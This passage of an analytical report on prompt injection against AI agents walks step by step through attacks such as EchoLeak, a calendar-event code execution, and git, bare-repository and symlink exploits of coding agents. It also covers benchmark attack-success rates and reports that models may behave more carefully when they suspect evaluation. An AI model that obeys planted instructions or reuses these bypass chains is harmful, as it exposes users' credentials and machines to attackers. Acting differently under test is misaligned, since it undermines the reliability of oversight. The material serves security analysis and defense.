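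This is easy to miss in the programmer's case because she also ran the repository's tests, and a malicious test could have stolen her keys as ordinary malware does. But to plant such a test, the attacker would have to get code past the project's reviewers. Instructions aimed at an agent can be plain prose in a setup guide, and on many projects anyone can post a bug report that an agent may later read.

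The maker of ordinary software can usually patch a flaw once someone finds it, and the attack then stops working against everyone who updates. mbgsec's *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* (2025) argues that patching doesn't work for prompt injection, because after a vendor blocks one prompt, another will surface, often on the same day. The way researchers look for weaknesses has changed too. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* describes how researchers at the security company Varonis found a chain of three vulnerabilities in Microsoft's assistant by asking it about its own guardrails, without hunting for bugs in the code. Microsoft did patch that chain, so vendors can evidently fix some of these flaws.

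Finally, desktop operating systems largely treat all programs that a user runs as equally trustworthy because she chose to run them. That choice is a much weaker reason to trust an agent, since she can research its maker before installing it but can't check every text it will read.

### A database query and a prompt

Suppose a web shop lets customers look up their orders by name. The developer takes whatever a visitor types and inserts it into a command in SQL, the language that most business databases use:

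```
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '[name]'
```

A visitor who types `Alice` gets Alice's orders. A visitor who types `x' OR '1'='1` turns the command into this:

```
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = 'x' OR '1'='1'
```

The quotation mark after the x ends the name early, so the database treats the rest as part of the condition. Since '1'='1' is true for every row, the visitor gets everyone's orders. This attack is called SQL injection. The database followed the rules of SQL correctly, but the developer had written a program that let a name become part of a command.

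The repair is a parameterized query. The developer sends the command with a placeholder and supplies the name separately:

```
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = ?
```

The database works out from this text alone that the command has one condition, which compares one column with one value. The name then fills the place of the value. If a visitor types `x' OR '1'='1`, the database looks for a customer with that exact name and finds nobody. The developer doesn't have to list dangerous characters or guess what an attacker might try, because no string can add a condition. The fix is complete where it applies, but developers still have to use it everywhere, and a placeholder can't stand in for a table name.

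Now suppose the programmer asks her agent to summarize a web page about an error message. The harness builds a prompt along these lines:

```
Summarize this page for the user: [text of the page]
```

If the page contains a sentence telling AI assistants to look up the user's keys and put them in a web request, the prompt contains it too. So far the two cases match, because both programs join a trusted string to an untrusted one. The University of Texas at Austin slides therefore treat prompt injection as an old class of bug on a new surface and group it with SQL injection and cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants a script in a page that other people view.

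Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterized queries, which let the database fix the structure of a query before it handles the user's input. Prompt injection can't be repaired the same way, because a language model has no component that fixes the structure of the task before a web page's text arrives. The model predicts each token from all of the text so far.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) recommends a "hard separation" between trusted and untrusted content, but the method it describes is to put tags around outside text and tell the model to treat that text as non-authoritative. The harness can prevent an attacker from forging a closing tag, though it can't guarantee that the model will treat the tagged text that way. David C accepts that such marking makes injection harder. He is warier of filters for known bad phrases, since an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless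 ways.

Agents would face another difficulty even if a new kind of model separated instructions from data perfectly. A customer's name should never change the query, so the developer can rule that out altogether. But an agent is meant to follow the setup guide's legitimate steps, so it might also act on a false claim about what setup requires.

David C doubted in December 2025 that prompt injection will ever have a counterpart to the parameterized query. Researchers first described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. A decade of breaches led to better defaults, and the flaw is now rare in websites. He fears prompt injection will follow the same pattern as companies build generative AI into most of their applications. The comparison may be too hopeful, because web developers had a complete fix to adopt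 once they took SQL injection seriously.

### How browsers run strangers' code

Browsers seem to contradict much of this. People constantly visit websites owned by strangers, and their browsers run the strangers' code, usually without harm. Code seems more dangerous to accept from a stranger than English text, so if a browser can run the code safely, an agent should be able to read the text safely.

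Browsers achieve this without determining whether a script is malicious. A sandbox keeps a page's code away from the rest of the computer, so a script can't open the programmer's credentials file, even though the browser runs under her account and could. Under the same-origin policy, a script from one origin can't read or act on content from another. An origin is the combination of protocol, domain and port from which content came. If she has her bank open in one tab and a gossip site in another, the gossip site's script can't read her balance. Browsers reinforce the policy with site isolation, which puts different sites in separate processes. All of this relies on the browser being able to record with certainty where it fetched each piece of content.

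An agentic browser, in which an agent reads and operates pages for the user, loses track of where content came from. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) explains that such browsers often flatten a page into one text or image for the model, which erases the boundaries between a site's own content and a third party's. If the agent has read both a bank's page and a gossip site's page, the next click the model proposes may depend on both pages and on the user's request, so it has no single origin. The browser carries it out as the user's click anyway. *Mind the Web* (2025) adds that agents installed as browser extensions inherit access to the accounts the user is logged in to. The gossip site's script still can't reach the bank, but the agent can, because it has permission to work on both sites.

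Other protections fail in a similar way. Many sites strip scripts from visitors' comments before displaying them, but this doesn't remove a plain-English instruction to click a certain button. Browsers also leave some checks to the user, on the assumption that a person sees each page and performs each action.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) examined seven agentic browsers in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* and found that their makers restrict them to very different degrees. In the least restrictive designs, a malicious site that succeeds with a prompt injection can use the agent to steal content from other sites or forge the user's actions there. The researchers demonstrated a complete attack on OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and found that several other browsers met the preconditions for one. These attacks require a successful injection, and how often injections succeed has to be measured.

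*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for violations of the policy and reports that they are frequent even when nobody is attacking. Users often ask for tasks that involve such violations. Google gives the example of an agent that collects ingredients on one site and fills a shopping cart on another. The same-origin policy exists to stop scripts from moving data between sites like this, though people have always been able to do it by copy and paste. An agent is automated, as a script is, but it does errands that users used to do themselves, and the policy has no provision for that combination.

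The browser objection therefore supports separation but is weak evidence that agents without it are safe. Google acknowledges that a compromised agent can bypass site isolation if it is unrestricted, and Chrome's Origin Sets mechanism is meant to address this by limiting the sites an agent can deal with. Wang and colleagues added their own enforcement mechanism to an open-source agentic browser and report, from their own tests, that it enforced the policy with little slowdown while the agent remained useful. Both projects put the restriction in ordinary code around the model.

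Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) treats each website as a separate trust zone with its own private data. The programmer's coding agent starts with no such zones. Once she has downloaded the repository, her file system lists her as the owner of every file in it, including the setup guide, just as it does for her private notes and credentials. It doesn't record who wrote which passage. The agent's shell also lacks the restrictions a browser places on scripts, unless someone adds a sandbox.

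### EchoLeak, a vulnerability with a number

When researchers find a flaw in a product, it usually receives a CVE number, a public identifier that lets vendors and customers refer to the same problem. The system works best when the flaw is in a particular piece of software and an update removes it. EchoLeak, one of the best-known prompt injection attacks, has the number CVE-2025-32711.

The target was Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their email, files and chats. Outsiders can't use Copilot, but they can send email to people who do. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, used this to build an attack in several steps:

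1. The attacker sends an email whose instructions appear to address the human recipient and never mention AI, so Microsoft's classifier for injected prompts misses it. The email repeats the instructions under headings such as employee onboarding and leaves of absence, which makes Copilot more likely to retrieve it for a range of questions.
2. The employee asks Copilot about one of these subjects. Copilot retrieves the email along with internal material. Following the email, it writes an answer containing an image whose web address includes the most sensitive information in its context.
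3. Microsoft's software removes outside links from Copilot's answers, but it only recognizes the usual way of writing them in Markdown, a notation for formatting text. The attack uses another valid form, with the address on a separate line.
4. The employee's browser tries to load the image automatically. A security policy limits images to approved domains, but one of these belongs to a Microsoft Teams service that fetches outside addresses on request. The service contacts the attacker's server, and the secret arrives as part of the address.

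Ravia, who works on the research team behind the attack, compares the model to a suid binary, a Unix program that runs with its owner's permissions regardless of who starts it. The email's sender has few privileges and uses the model to reach data they aren't allowed to see. Copilot is therefore a confused deputy under the broad definition, but not under the narrow one, because the employee who asked the question was entitled to read the files.

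Aim Labs reported the problem in January 2025. According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft tried to fix it in April and found more issues in May. It finished the fix on its own servers before the public disclosure in June. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* gives the severity as 9.3 out of 10, and Microsoft found no affected customers.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft from an AI system in production, and describe earlier attacks as largely theoretical. Willison (2025) called it an extended variant of an attack he had already seen in a dozen products. Ravia's narrower claim, that EchoLeak was the first demonstration that neither relied on the user pointing a chatbot at a malicious page nor tightly limited what an attacker could steal, is easier to defend.

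The number covers a mixture of old and new problems. An incomplete link filter and an overly generous list of approved domains are conventional mistakes that vendors know how to correct. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft began stripping images and the unusual links from outside content. Such repairs close a path into or out of the system, but they don't give the model a boundary between a stranger's email and the company's documents, which is why mbgsec objects to the word "fixed". The objection goes too far here, since this theft no longer works, but an attacker who finds another way out can try the same trick again.

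### A report that Anthropic declined

In February 2026 the browser security company LayerX published an attack on Claude Desktop Extensions, which connect Anthropic's desktop application to other programs and services. The attack broadly resembles EchoLeak but has worse consequences, and Anthropic declined to fix the flaw. The extensions use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for giving models tools. One extension might read the user's Google Calendar, while another can run commands on her computer.

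LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* describes a calendar event called "Task Management". The event's text contained instructions to download a certain repository and run its build file. The user asked Claude to check her latest events and "take care of it". Claude passed the instructions from the calendar to the extension that runs commands, and the attacker's code ran on her machine. LayerX itself rated the flaw 10 out of 10 for severity.

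Anthropic replied that the flaw "falls outside our current threat model", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*. A spokesperson pointed out that the target must have deliberately installed these tools and allowed them to run without prompts, and advised the same caution as with any third-party software. She added in CSO Online's *Anthropic’s DXT poses “critical RCE vulnerability” by running with full system privileges* (2026) that the user's configuration and their system's existing controls define the security boundary.

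LayerX answers that calendar data should never reach such a tool without the user's explicit and informed consent. It also contrasts the extensions with those for Google's Chrome browser, which run in a sandbox. Roy Ben Alta, who runs an AI company, told CSO Online that chaining actions together is the purpose of an agent, and called this "the architecture, not a bug". Rock Lambros, who runs a security firm, disagreed. He told the publication, in effect, that Anthropic had already built a sandbox for Claude Code, so it could hardly present the lack of one here as just how agents work.

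The user did grant the permissions, as Anthropic says, but she granted them to each tool separately, and the danger came from using the tools together. The advice about third-party software also fits the older model of security. A careful user could inspect both extensions, correctly conclude that their developers were honest, and still lose control of her machine to a calendar event. LayerX's position has a weakness too, because the user asked Claude to take care of her events, and some people would want it to carry out a task they had scheduled themselves. Claude may not be able to tell from the text alone whether a colleague or an attacker added it.

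A vulnerability has traditionally meant a way to break a rule the product was supposed to enforce. EchoLeak got past Copilot's classifier, link filter and list of approved domains. Claude's extensions had no barrier between the calendar and the command tool, so LayerX didn't have to bypass one. Under the traditional definition, a vendor can have fewer vulnerabilities by building fewer barriers.

One alternative is to judge an attack by its outcome. Microsoft (2023) added AI-specific categories to its severity criteria. Under the current version, a prompt injection is critical if it lets an attacker take another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without any interaction from the user. The calendar attack would probably qualify in a Microsoft product, since the victim only had to make an ordinary request, as in EchoLeak. For Windows, Microsoft raises a vulnerability's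 rating when it can be combined with by-design behavior to do more damage. That rule requires a vulnerability, whereas the calendar attack combines two things the product does by design.

If vulnerabilities are judged by outcome, any agent that reads strangers' text and can act on it may have to count as permanently vulnerable, and a CVE that no update can close gives customers little guidance. In the calendar case, though, a sandbox, or a confirmation before calendar data reaches the command tool, would have blocked the attack or limited the damage. LayerX's own researcher thinks the repair would take weeks and a full redesign, which makes it difficult but doesn't show that it's impossible.

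Vendors have not settled on a common rule. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. They found that 36% had no channel for reporting flaws and that only 48 vendors, or 18%, mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies. They also found that 71% accept reports of prompt injection, compared with 91% for flaws that violate a stated security goal. The 71% can't describe all 264 vendors, because so few of their policies mention AI.

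Some disputes don't involve a model's behavior. For example, Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic declined to change how MCP starts programs on the user's computer, calling the behavior "expected", although user-controlled input can go directly into a command. According to a researcher quoted by Willison, Google classified an attack on its coding tool Antigravity as intended behavior. Google's page for security researchers lists data theft and code execution through prompt injection as "known issues" that Google is working on but doesn't pay rewards for.

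### Checking every access, and checking what will actually run

Some old rules of software security apply to agents unchanged. One is that a reference monitor must check every access, whatever route a program takes. EchoLeak succeeded partly because the image policy checked only the first address, which belonged to Microsoft, and nothing checked where the Teams service would send the data next. The coding agents that Li and colleagues tested had a similar gap when the shell made a write that the file tool had refused. Their survey suggests that such gaps are common. Of 116 mechanisms from operating systems textbooks, they judged only 11 to have a true equivalent in agents and 65 to be missing. Most of the missing mechanisms were protections.

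Another rule is that nothing should change between the check and the use. In the classic attack, a program confirms that a file is harmless, and the attacker replaces the file just before the program opens it. LayerX's calendar event allows the same attack because it only names a repository. Someone could inspect the event and the repository, find nothing wrong, and approve the task, and the attacker could still change the build file before the agent downloads it.

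Agents widen this gap because they often work for a long time and change files along the way. The programmer might approve a command that runs a setup script, and another step in the same task might rewrite the script before it runs. Saved conversations have the same problem. Li and colleagues inserted a forged record into the stored transcripts of Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, and when they resumed the sessions, all three loaded it as a message from the user. A harness can guard against both by computing a cryptographic fingerprint of the script or transcript at the time of the check, storing it where the agent can't write, and refusing to continue if the contents no longer match.

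## How often do current agents follow a stranger's instructions?

The example of the failing test assumed that the model would obey the stranger's passage, but real models often don't. In tests published in 2026, the attack success rate (the share of attack attempts that produce the attacker's intended action) ranges from zero for some agents to above 90% for others. Part of that range comes from differences between models. The rest comes from who wrote the attacks, whether the attacker could revise them after a failure, and what the testers counted as success.

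### How developers make models resist

Developers train models to respect the role labels that the harness puts on messages, so a model should not treat text in a tool result as a command. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes this as training models to distinguish trusted from untrusted instructions.

Developers also use special delimiters to separate trusted text from the rest of the prompt, a method called Spotlighting. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model is less likely to lose track of the request.

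A separate program can also scan tool results before the model reads them. In Claude Code, a probe checks web pages, files and tool outputs, and if something looks like an injection, the system adds a warning to the model's context. The warning is only more text, so the model may ignore it. Other detectors withhold the suspicious document altogether, along with whatever the agent needed from it. If a detector withheld the programmer's setup guide, her agent would lose the legitimate setup steps too. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports that under one attack, an agent protected by the detector PromptGuard finished the user's task only 16.19% of the time.

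### Attackers who adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defenses like these and broke every one, fully or substantially, though most had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A real attacker can study a defense before attacking it, and the team criticized the defenses' inventors for testing instead against fixed lists of known attacks or generic attack programs that took no account of the defense.

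In the team's own attacks, a program repeatedly proposed a text, tried it on the defended system, scored the result and revised the text. In one version, a language model rewrote the most promising candidates. In another, the attacking model learned from each result through reinforcement learning. The team also held an online competition in which more than 500 people wrote attacks by hand.

Two of the 12 defenses mainly address jailbreaks, in which the user is the one trying to make the model misbehave. These are some of the results for prompt injection:

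| Defense | Method | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching | Mark or repeat text in the prompt | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Train the model on examples of attacks | 2% | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Scan text with a detector | Not given here | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Scan text with a detector | Not given here | 71% |
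| MELON | Run the model twice and compare | Not given here | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Attackers can adapt to defenses such as MELON, which runs the agent once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a request to summarize the tool results. If the same tool call appears in both runs, the tool results must have prompted it, because the second run lacked the user's request. Attackers who knew this wrote injections telling the model to only summarize if that was its task, so that the malicious call would appear only in the first run.

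One successful attack on prompt sandwiching, like the passage in the setup guide, presented the attacker's actions as a prerequisite for the user's task. Repeating the task does little to counter instructions presented as part of it.

The percentages in the last column show how often a persistent attacker eventually succeeds, not the chance that one planted passage works. The attackers had ample computing power and could see the detectors' confidence scores, which a stranger editing a setup guide normally can't. But on a selected subset of scenarios, human participants with only limited feedback collectively succeeded in all of them, while the search program succeeded in 69%. Nasr and colleagues concede that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attacks. They also point out that no experiment can prove a defense robust, because failing to break it doesn't show that it can't be broken.

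Attack programs have improved since then. OpenAI built a model, GPT-Red, to write injections, and reports that it succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. OpenAI now trains its own models against GPT-Red. This looks close to the one kind of training that Nasr and colleagues expected to help, in which the attacks keep improving while the model trains. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the share of indirect injections the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. But those attacks came from GPT-Red's evaluations, and an attacker using different methods might do better.

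Training a model on more attacks may not make it safer. Help Net Security describes an experiment in which researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH trained one copy of a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 7,132 working attacks found by one program, and another copy on 4,282 found by a second program. The copy trained on the larger collection did worse against attacks that neither had seen. At worst, attackers hijacked 19 of its 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the other copy. The sample was small and the researchers had picked known weak spots, but the pattern held in three of their four setups. They think the programs kept rewording the same few tricks. Their own training method rewards the attacker for finding new techniques. It kept the success rate of standard attacks below 0.5% on average, though attackers with about 250 tries still hijacked up to 10% of the 40 tasks.

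### Seventy-two scenarios, ten runs each

Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs to compare Claude Code with Codex, both coding agents of the kind the programmer uses, and published the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Trajectory Labs tested the versions publicly available on 17 July 2026. It wrote 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each one ten times, for a total of 720 attempts. An attempt succeeded if the agent took an action that would have done irreversible harm outside the test, such as sending away sensitive data.

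| Agent | Mode | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Auto mode, with a classifier reviewing actions | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models, on average | Permission checks bypassed | 0.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | Auto-review, with a second model reviewing some commands | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | Full Access | 19.03% |

The percentages for GPT-5.6 Sol correspond to 42 and 137 successes in 720 attempts. If the 0.09% is an average over the same three Claude models, it corresponds to two successes in 2,160 attempts. Nearly all of the resistance in this test therefore came from the models, which left very little for auto mode to stop.

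Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, but it discloses how the attacks were developed. The testers optimized them against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. Such attacks would probably work better on other Claude models than on OpenAI's, so the gap between the companies is if anything more impressive. But the zero comes from attacks that nobody had revised against Opus 5 or auto mode.

Both agents also used a plain browser connection that Trajectory Labs had built, so the tests did not include the safeguards in the two companies' own browser extensions. GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on tasks that involved a browser, so its figures may apply less to an agent that only reads files and runs commands. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published.

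Willison wrote that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem. A few weeks later, Willison (2026) relayed a claim by Johann Rehberger, whom he considers one of the most credible researchers in the field. Rehberger said he had found a way to get Claude Code, running Opus 5 in auto mode, to execute an attacker's code without detecting the attack, and that it worked 80% of the time. This figure and the zero can both be correct, because his figure describes one carefully built attack, whereas the zero describes 72 scenarios built for another model.

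### Cheaper models and newer models

Many companies run their agents on cheaper models than these. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) reports test results for 27 models and uses them to argue for ScopeGate, a check on tool calls. The average attack rate was 0.603 for the 12 cheaper models and 0.189 for the 15 flagship models. GPT-4o mini attempted the forbidden action in every trial, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in none.

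These rates count every trial in which a model proposed an unauthorized action, even though the test software then blocked it. A deployed agent with other safeguards would therefore do less harm than the figures suggest. Mellafe Zuvic gives no confidence interval for the gap between the groups, and both contain models with high rates. He also grouped the models by his own inference about which ones businesses use for high-volume work.

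His comparison of wordings is more useful for judging the setup guide. A test that uses only blunt commands can make a model look much safer than it is. Mistral Large attempted the harmful action in 2.7% of trials when the request was blunt and in 45.9% when the same request was presented as a step that the user's task required. For Gemma 3 12B, the rates were zero and 57.1%.

Price isn't a reliable guide to how well models in the same family resist prompt injection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports OpenAI's own figures for indirect attacks, in which Sol, the most capable version, did worse (3.77%) than Luna (2.94%). But the other versions did worse than Sol in a different test, whose results Anthropic published and Schneier (2026) quotes in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*.

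That test comes from Gray Swan, a security company that collects attacks through public competitions. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and two government AI institutes, describe one of these competitions. Anthropic reports that an attacker has a 0.2% chance of success against Opus 5 on one attempt and 2.0% within 15. It also reports rates within 15 attempts of 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In its system card, OpenAI reports 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra within 15 attempts. That figure is not comparable with Opus 5's 2.0%, because OpenAI reports 27.0% for Sol where Anthropic reports 20.0%, so the two companies evidently did not run the same test under the same conditions.

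PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests many of the same models on office tasks, such as analyzing a bond portfolio, with attacks based on ones the company found in real products. The attacks succeeded least often against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at 2.4%. The rate was 7.6% for GPT-6 Astra, 10.0% for both Claude Opus 5 and the newer Claude Fable 5.2, 33.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 91.4% for xAI's Grok 4.5. The margins of error for Astra and the two Claude models are about four percentage points, so their order means little. PromptArmor is a security vendor that advertises how often its attacks succeed, so it has a reason to choose effective ones. Still, the 10.0% for Opus 5 is a reason not to generalize from the zero that Trajectory Labs reported.

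The success rate of attacks also depends on the setting. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.8's browser agent succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% with them, according to VentureBeat's report on Anthropic's system card. No attack on Opus 5 succeeded in browser tests across 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

All of these measured rates may also be too low, because a model may be more careful when it suspects a test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the two newest Claude models voiced suspicion of being under evaluation more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behavior in real settings harder to predict.

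### A thousand hostile encounters

Let *p* be the chance that one hostile text succeeds and *n* the number of hostile texts an agent reads. If the encounters are independent, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Trajectory Labs measured a rate of 0.09% without auto mode, so *p* is 0.0009. The chance that all attacks fail over 1,000 encounters is (0.9991)^1000, or about 0.41, which leaves a 59% chance that at least one gets through.

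A single programmer may never encounter a thousand hostile texts, since most of what her agent reads is harmless, but a thousand is a small number for the maker of a popular agent. If its customers ran a million sessions and one in a thousand involved a hostile text, there would be 1,000 encounters. Nobody has good figures for the actual proportion. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that prompt injection or tool poisoning (hiding instructions in a tool's description) appeared in 22% of the MCP servers that Ox Security had flagged, and in 26% of flagged "skills", which are add-ons for agents. These percentages cover only flagged components, so they don't show how often an ordinary download contains such text.

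The assumption of independence is also doubtful. Where testers have reported both a single attempt and many, the formula predicts too much:

| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Nearly 100% | 78.6% |

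The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat. VentureBeat also reports no successes in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. The shortfall probably arises because some situations are much harder to attack than others, so an attacker who has failed 50 times in a hard situation will probably fail on the next try too.

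An average success rate of 0.09% could mean that every hostile text works nine times in 10,000, or that nine texts in 10,000 work every time and the rest never work. If the programmer's agent read one random text a thousand times, the chance of at least one success would be 59% in the first case and 0.09% in the second. If it read a thousand different random texts, the chance would be 59% in both cases.

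However, attackers choose a text by testing rather than at random. Anyone can install Claude Code or Codex, try texts until one works, and then plant only that one. The victim's agent has to read it only once. The success rate over many attempts is therefore more relevant than it may seem, because the attacker can make the failed attempts on his own machine. For the same reason, the formula's prediction can be too low as well as too high.

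Zero successful attacks in 720 attempts doesn't firmly exclude a true success rate of 0.4%, because 720 independent attempts at that rate would all fail about 6% of the time. At the same rate, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 encounters is about 98%. But Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and runs of the same scenario probably tend to end the same way. If they always did, the evaluation would amount to 72 independent attempts, and a true rate as high as 4% would produce no successes about 5% of the time. The reasonable upper limit lies somewhere between 0.4% and 4%, and it applies only to attacks resembling those 72.

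### Whether a low rate is enough

A low rate is not enough for a security engineer, who compares the defense with a parameterized query, which no customer name can subvert. Nasr and colleagues likewise say that a defense can't count as robust if any adaptive attack defeats it. An attacker chooses the text and the moment, and keeps trying until something works. By this standard, 0.09% and 19.03% are both failures, although the lower rate makes the attacker work harder. David C takes the same view and advises designing the system as if the injection had already succeeded.

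A risk manager would ask how much the failures cost. If each attack succeeds with probability *p* and each success costs *L*, the expected loss over *n* encounters is *n* × *p* × *L*. A company may reasonably accept that loss when the agent's work is worth more, and businesses tolerate some fraud and theft for the same reason. Anthropic takes roughly this position on auto mode, which it says reduces risk for most users but doesn't eliminate it. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

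The risk manager's argument is sound when *L* has a limit. If the programmer's agent works on a disposable copy of the repository, on a machine without secrets, the worst outcome is probably the loss of an afternoon's work, and 0.09% is a good rate. If the agent can read keys that open her employer's cloud account, one successful attack could cost more than the agent will ever earn back, and a small *p* is little help in judging whether she can afford the risk.

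The calculation also treats *p* as fixed, though attackers can try to raise it. The measured rate for Opus 5 in auto mode was zero in July, but by the end of August Rehberger claimed a success rate of 80% for a single attack. An agent maker's losses can also arrive together, because an attacker who finds a text that works can plant it in many repositories before the maker learns of it.

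## How have agents with file and shell access been turned against their users?

In January 2026 the security company Pillar reported a way to break out of the restrictions on Codex. The people who screened the report for OpenAI couldn't reproduce it because the model refused to follow the planted instruction. In *GitPwned*, Fogel (2026) recalls having to explain that the refusal didn't matter, because a model may refuse nine times and comply on the tenth, and what happens then depends on the software around it. In this case, nothing in that software would have stopped the attack.

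Researchers disclosed such attacks on coding agents in 2025 and 2026, nearly all of them demonstrations. The agents' checks ran, but Commey argues that many of the attacks exploit the same fault, in which a check approves a name, such as a path or a command, and a later step connects that name to an object the check never examined.

### A command on the safe list

Codex ran most commands in a sandbox and asked the user before doing anything risky. But it had a built-in list of commands presumed safe, which it ran outside the sandbox without asking. One was `git show`, which normally displays a past change in Git, the program most programmers use to record a project's history. Codex recognized the command by its first two words, but `git show` also has options that write its output to a file and control what the output contains.

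In Fogel's demonstration, a user asks Codex to help with a changelog and points it to outside documentation. Whoever controls the documentation can hide an instruction in it. If the model follows the instruction, it proposes a `git show` command that overwrites the project's Git configuration, and the command passes the check. That configuration can name a program for Git to use when it compares files. The next time the user runs `git diff` to review her changes, Git starts the attacker's program under her account. Fogel's program only opened the calculator, but an attacker's could have stolen her keys. In the same demonstration, Codex asked before running `curl`, a program for transferring data over the network.

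OpenAI rated the flaw 8.6 out of 10 for severity, paid a bounty, and released a fix on 4 February, four weeks after the report. According to the vulnerability database entry *WS-2026-0013* (2026), Codex now inspects the arguments of Git commands and asks for approval if a command could do more than read. Inspecting these arguments is difficult. Fogel warns that Git has a great many options, each of which someone would have to examine, and Commey points out that Git accepts shortened spellings of them.

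Anthropic made the same mistake with Claude Code, whose list of read-only commands also let through options that could run code or write files. Commey cites 2025 research by RyotaK, of GMO Flatt Security, who found eight ways to attack Claude Code. Codex had a different flaw that year. It took its sandbox's boundaries from a working directory that the model had generated, so the model could choose where it was allowed to write.

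### A repository inside the repository

The attack on GitHub's Copilot CLI, another coding agent that runs in a terminal, exploits the way Git looks for its configuration. It doesn't require the model to follow anyone's instructions.

A Git configuration file can name commands that Git runs during routine operations. Cloning a stranger's repository is normally safe in this respect, because Git doesn't copy the stranger's configuration. But Git also recognizes "bare" repositories, which contain a project's history and settings without its working files. An attacker can put a bare repository inside an ordinary folder of the project, and Git will copy it along with everything else. If someone then runs Git inside that folder, Git may treat the folder as a repository and apply the attacker's settings.

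OSV's *GHSA-9ccr-r5hg-74gf* (2026), a copy of GitHub's advisory, lists a pull request (a proposed change to the project), a dependency, and the cloned repository itself as ways the folder can arrive. Once the agent enters the folder and runs a command like `git status`, the attacker's command runs on the user's machine without her approval and can steal credentials or change files.

The agent chose a harmless command, and Git did what its settings specified. Even a model that resisted every prompt injection would have been exposed, and so would a person. The behavior is older than coding agents, and Commey cites a 2022 advisory by Justin Steven that described it in code editors and shell prompts. Agents make it more dangerous because they constantly run Git commands in unfamiliar folders that no one has judged safe.

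GitHub fixed the flaw in version 1.0.43 by configuring Git to ignore bare repositories unless someone has named them explicitly. MITRE's public record, *CVE-2026-45033*, includes an assessment that the US cybersecurity agency CISA made two days after the advisory appeared. CISA listed exploitation as "poc" (proof of concept), meaning that a demonstration was public but CISA had no reliable evidence of real attacks. In September 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance described a related attack called GitSpawn, which Commey lists as affecting seven agents.

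### A settings file that led somewhere else

A symbolic link is a file that contains only the path of another file, and programs that open the link normally get the other file. In *GhostApproval*, the security company Wiz describes putting such a link in a repository under the name of a project settings file. The link led to the file in the user's home directory that lists who may log in to her machine remotely. The README told readers to add a line to the settings file during setup, and that line contained the attacker's login key.

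Anyone who could get a user to clone a repository could try to get this key installed. An agent that followed the README would write to the login file with its user's authority. The attacker could then log in without a password if the machine accepted remote logins, which many laptops don't. Wiz also used links to a shell startup file. The commands in that file run whenever the user opens a terminal, so this method doesn't depend on remote logins.

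Wiz tested six assistants, and all of them followed the link in some form. They differed in what they asked the user:

- Claude Code, Cursor and Google's Antigravity asked for approval but showed the name of the link, so the user appeared to be approving a small change inside her project.
- Amazon Q Developer and Windsurf wrote to the file first and then offered to undo the change.
- Augment wrote without asking. It also read a test file of cloud credentials through a link and displayed the contents in the chat.

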